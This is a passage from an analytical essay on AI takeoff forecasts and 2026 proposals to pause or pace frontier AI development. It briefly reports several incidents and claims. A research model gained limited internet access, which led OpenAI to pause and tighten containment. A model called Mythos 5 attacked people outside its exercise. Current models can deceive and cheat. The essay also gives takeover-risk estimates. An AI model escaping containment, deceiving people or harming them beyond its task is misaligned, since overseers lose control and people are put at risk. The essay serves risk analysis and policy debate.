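| **Extend the gain in research speed per point on Epoch AI's index** | July or December 2027 |
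| **Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work** | Mid-2028 |
| **Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate** | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date, partly because each step of automation in it speeds up the next. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated histories in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved back, because most of the kept histories show faster growth than that.

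The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on Anthropic data covering the same few months. The figure of 1.7 also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that the true share is below half, the figure falls below 1.5.

The estimate surprised the group. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If a forecaster had trusted that model and a rival equally, and the rival had given the same result a 40% chance, the forecaster should now favour the rival by at least ten to one. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusion. This uncertainty is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates as well as to move it earlier.

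### How earlier forecasts turned out

The group's dates have moved a long way in a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, less than three months before the November update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly and felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

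Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that most of the AI 2027 scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this figure to about 75% in July, after more data had come in. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had given 75% from the start, though they consider that a worse guide. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

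By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario may therefore have been too slow on the measure that matters most for takeoff, though it was too fast on most others in 2025.

This record is a reason to take the group seriously about the direction of change, but to expect its dates to be wrong by a year or more. It is weak evidence about the most alarming part of the forecast. The group graded its own predictions, and those predictions cover a period when AI did little of the research. Events in 2025 could not test what the group expects once AI does all of the research, or what such an AI would want.

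### Christiano's current view

Christiano argued in 2018 that weaker versions of a powerful AI would come first and already be valuable. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview he gave as a private citizen, he estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the same period closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster at full speed.

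Dividing the 10% figure by the one-in-three figure does not give the risk from a superintelligence once it exists, because the one-in-three figure is conditional on no slowdown, while the 10% figure includes the possibility of one.

Superintelligence within a year would probably count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic test. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if it then doubled in one, the four-year doubling that defines a slow takeoff would not have come first. His argument about weaker versions has held up better so far. But if AI research becomes automated, the later stages could follow one another too quickly to show up in economic output. Christiano sees very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth".

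Patel has also shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. His main reason is that AI has improved quickly in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and he thinks much of AI research is similar. One reader replied that AI was doing nothing like this in his own daily work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that current models learn too poorly on the job to replace most office workers.

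The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* found the year's evidence less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with messy tasks such as running a real café and shop. The presenter recorded it before the attack on Hugging Face, and so before METR's report.

### What divides Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the 2024 survey of returns to research, now works at Google DeepMind. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether a software intelligence explosion will soon fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

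Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects this to speed up progress sharply, quickly eliminating weaknesses such as AI's need for far more data than people. Erdil finds the evidence for such a feedback loop insufficient. His median date for full automation of work is 2040, though he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027. A chapter of his earlier interview with Patel is called "AGI will take another 3 decades", so he too seems to have brought his dates forward.

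Patel reports that the two agreed on more than he expected. Both think that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if safety may require a treaty. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause.

They also disagreed about how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice. They discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. Grown children often surpass their parents and still care about them, because they share a nature and an upbringing. Invaders have their own purposes, so good behavior before they arrived would be weak evidence of how they would act afterward.

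The experiments on language models give each comparison some support. Models reuse human characters, as descendants might, but Mythos 5 attacked people outside its exercise even when it could recognise the harm. A model that is nice now is more likely to stay nice if its niceness comes from a character learned from people than if it depends on developers catching bad behaviour.

This second disagreement could matter as much as the first. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 15%, and the chance that the resulting AIs turn on people at 20%, faces a 3% risk. With 55% and 60%, the risk is 33%, which is eleven times higher. The estimates of an explosion differ by a factor of about 3.7 and the estimates about motives by a factor of 3, so the two disagreements contribute almost equally. The date also affects how much people can learn about motives beforehand.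 If Erdil is right about 2040, they have about 14 years to find out whether the niceness lasts.

AI that surpasses humans might also take time to become vastly superhuman. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives two reasons: training data make it easier to improve up to the human level than beyond it, and an AI may beat experts in one kind of contest while remaining foolish in ways that rule out real genius.

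### Pauses and proposals in 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

OpenAI then stopped some of its own work twice. Axios reported that the first pause, which the company announced on 18 August, halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI describes the second in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and continually uses its strongest models to test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

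Both pauses were short and did more to give the company time for repairs than to slow the takeoff. But they suggest that a leading company can stop briefly without falling behind, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for the top score on Epoch AI's index in November.

The best-known proposal for a longer slowdown comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to slow down. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Because today's models can deceive and cheat, he thinks studying them for an extra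 year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, with a government agency able to extend the wait substantially. He calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

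### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project supports the wait but thinks it is much too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates of how long different measures would delay AI. The estimates are medians of wide ranges, and those in the first two rows assume the rule covers every improvement to a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
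|---|---|---|
| **Wait of 60–90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| **Wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

According to the same modelling, postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Waiting before using each new model in research lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.5 and a new model every three months, the thousandfold gain came at month 36, and the last model was four times as efficient as the one before. If the company must also wait three months before using each model in its research, the thousandfold gain comes at month 48, and the last model is only 2.4 times as efficient as the one before. The company builds 16 models instead of 12.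 The wait therefore gives people more time and more intermediate systems to learn from, which is what supporters of a natural slow takeoff hope for. The delay is longer than in Lifland's estimates mainly because the takeoff in this example lasts for years.

### The case for an international pause

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long safety work will take. He thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. Making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone cannot be enough.

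The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The group would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on officials to block models that seem unsafe.

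Supporters disagree about what a company should do before any such deal. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also prefers a global pause but opposes companies stopping alone with no plan for what follows. If the race goes on, he wants careful companies to be in front. They could then "burn the lead" by spending a head start of, say, six months on alignment research with AI just short of superintelligence.

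Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company can pause on condition that others follow, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody joins. This answers the worry about giving up the lead for nothing, provided the pause is short. The company must also judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals are following, and Irving accepts that companies rarely act on such evidence.

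### Theft and rivals abroad

A slowdown achieves little if someone steals the AI and continues developing it. Christiano worries that a company might build a very powerful AI, see it misbehaving and try to delay, but then have to press ahead because thieves had taken the model or the methods behind it. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July through two employees' accounts, and argues that a hostile state would find theft easy.

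Theft is therefore a weak objection to slowing down now, before there is a superhuman AI researcher to steal, but a strong objection to slowing down late. Christiano draws the same conclusion and wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

Rivals could also catch up through their own research. Amodei opposes a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that it can, because its main advantage is computing power. America has about nine times as much as China, and this lead of several years matters much more than its research lead of a few months. American companies could hold back research while still selling the AI they have. If both countries had equally good models, America could run about nine copies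 for each Chinese one.

That is a good answer to the fear of falling behind economically or militarily, but a weaker one to the fear of losing control, because one dangerous system could do enormous harm even if others run many better ones. The best Chinese models were only months behind in August, despite relying on far fewer chips, so America could probably gain only a little time by acting alone.

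### Who sets the pace, and what it costs

Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf also asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. If the leading companies design a limit on speed, it could protect them from competition.

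A wait that applies only to models well beyond the existing frontier would hold back the leader most and let others catch up, whereas a costly licence for every developer would help the leader stay ahead. Amodei's plan lets the government block models and puts outside evaluators inside the companies. Lifland supports both measures and expects disputed and badly informed decisions, but prefers them to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits. The power to block models would still be considerable, and a government could misuse it to favour a loyal company.

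Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would be permanent in practice. Wolajacy argues that AI advances quickly because investors expect it to, and that if they lost confidence, progress would depend only on the slow improvement of chips. Wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

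Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that development would stop for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a burning man who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. Her reply is persuasive for a technology that already makes a lot of money and that several countries know how to build. If AI would have brought cures sooner, more people would still die because of a delay, and the number would grow with the length of the pause, so this is a serious argument against waiting for decades but hardly one against waiting 90 days.

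### What a deliberate slowdown keeps of a natural one

Some of the safety people expect from a natural slow takeoff comes from having more time, which a deliberate slowdown also provides. Researchers can study faults, governments can write laws, and a three-month lead still means only a small difference in ability. A complete pause on new models gives up one advantage of a slow takeoff, the chance to learn from new intermediate systems. People could study only the existing ones, though Amodei thinks there is plenty left to learn from them.

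Chips can also pile up during a pause. Consider the smooth example with *r* at 1.5, where the company's supply of chips doubles after a year and its research effort doubles with it. Without a pause, the thousandfold gain takes 19 months. If the company stops for the first year, the gain comes at month 25, only six months later, and the takeoff itself lasts 13 months instead of 19. A cap on computing power for research would prevent this, but only while it stayed in force.

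The largest difference is that people can cheat on an agreement. When hard problems slow takeoff, every developer faces the same obstacles, but under a treaty, a state that secretly carries on can gain the kind of lead that makes a hard takeoff dangerous. If that state ignores a one-year pause, its AI ends up twice as capable as everyone else's if capability doubles once a year, and about 1,000 times as capable if it doubles ten times a year. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if it begins before AI research is fully automatic, when a violation that inspectors miss for a few months produces less progress.
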